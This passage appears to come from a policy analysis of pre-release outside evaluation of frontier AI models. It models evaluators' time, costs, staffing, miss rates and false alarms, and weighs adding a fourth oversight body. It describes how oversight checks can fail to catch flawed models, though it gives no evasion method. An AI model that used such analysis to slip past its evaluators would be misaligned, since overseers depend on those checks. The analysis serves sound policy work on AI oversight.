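The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. A longer period may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much that the test results no longer apply to the version it releases.

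An added body adds no time if it can work alongside the others, but governments may insist on going first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wants to go first with new OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the US review took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and the UK institute then took 20 business days, the two would take about two months. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days for the US review alone.

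Review can also limit a release without stopping it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and planned to make them generally available in the following weeks.

The sums are small compared with the cost of developing frontier models, but large for a non-profit or university. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI tokens (the units of text for which developers charge) for one METR investigation of OpenAI cost $400,000, which OpenAI paid. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that it could usefully spend about $5 million on each of its three main workstreams in 2026, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), even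 one run of a standard coding benchmark can cost thousands of dollars for some models, which makes independent testing too expensive for small academic groups.

Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded assessments could draw evaluators away from pre-release testing, because few organisations can do either. If a fourth body hired its staff from the first three, the miss rates of those three could rise. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

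It is uncertain whether improving a body costs less than adding one. In *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, Jones collects estimates of what it takes to halve the failure rate of an engineered system. The estimate based on military equipment data is 20% more development spending. The engineer Eberhardt Rechtin's rule of thumb is that it takes as much effort again as the original development. The estimate from a study of five defence systems is about 11.6 times the original cost.

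If oversight bodies followed Rechtin's rule, halving one body's miss rate would cost as much as setting up a fourth body, but the fourth body would cut the joint miss rate by 19%, rather than 13%. If the military figure applied, the government could halve all three bodies' miss rates for 60% of the cost of a fourth body and cut the joint miss rate by at least 21%. Both cost estimates come from hardware, so they mainly show how much the better choice depends on the cost of halving a miss rate, which nobody has measured for AI testing.

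### False alarms

Each added body can also wrongly flag a safe model. If each body wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the errors are independent, at least one of three bodies flags 14.3% of them, and at least one of four flags 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). Shared causes of error lower the total. If half of each body's false alarms came from a cause that misled all four, at least one body would flag 12.1% of safe models. If all of the false alarms came from such a cause, the total would be 5%. An exposed body's overlap with the others makes it bad at catching what they missed, but also less likely to raise a new false alarm.

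Under the earlier assumption that 1 release in 20 contains a catastrophic flaw, a fourth body adds about four false alarms per 100 releases if its false alarms are independent of the other bodies'. An exposed body prevents one miss in about 4,000 releases, so it raises about 164 extra false alarms for every miss it prevents. For an outside body that also misses 20% of flaws, the number is 39.

The harm from each false alarm depends on how long it delays a release, which might be a few days or, for a serious one, much longer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Nothing suggests that this was a false alarm. But if every false alarm caused a six-week delay, an exposed fourth body would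 cause a total of 19 years of delay across all the affected models for each miss it prevented, and an outside one would cause four and a half years. Preventing a single catastrophe could justify even 19 years of delay, but this is much less clear if most of the flaws that get through never cause one.

The 81% comparison also leaves out false alarms. A machine that flagged 19% of models at random would miss 81% of flaws, independently of every other body. It would lower the joint miss rate as much as the exposed body does, but it would also flag 19% of safe models. A weak outside body is a good substitute only if it flags flawed models more often than safe ones.

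One remedy is to act only when at least two of the four bodies flag a model. If false alarms are independent, this rule would stop only 1.4% of safe models. But at a β of 0.1, it would let through 4.1% of catastrophic flaws, more than three bodies would if one flag were enough. Giving existing bodies more time and access could avoid this trade-off, because evaluators who can repeat their tests should raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer flaws.

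### The case for another exposed body

An exposed body may be much cheaper than an outside body. A review of a developer's report needs a few experts and one document, while embedded evaluators may need vetting, company-managed devices and supervised workspaces. In the example, the outside body catches 209 of the 261 remaining flaws and the exposed body catches 50. The exposed body therefore prevents more misses per dollar if it costs less than about 24% as much. Buying several exposed bodies adds little, because all those a government could add would together catch at most 61 of the 261.

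It may also be quicker to set up. Stan reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, and several generations of models will probably appear before then. A 19% cut that starts now could prevent more misses over the next two years than an 80% cut that starts two years from now. The exposed body could begin with borrowed tests and build its own later, so it wouldn't have to remain exposed.

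Public trust is a separate benefit. Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors and insurers need justified confidence before they rely on AI in high-stakes settings, and that a developer's own assurances cannot provide that confidence. An exposed body can confirm that a company did what it promised, even if it seldom finds a new flaw. But people may take its approval as evidence that the model is safe, even though at a β of 0.1 it misses 81% of the flaws that reach it.

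An added body could prevent more escapes by deterrence than by detection if developers fix more flaws because they expect another check. If the mere presence of an exposed fourth body reduced the number of models with catastrophic flaws by a fifth, it would prevent as many escapes as halving β. It would have to reduce that number by three quarters to match an outside body that had no deterrent effect.
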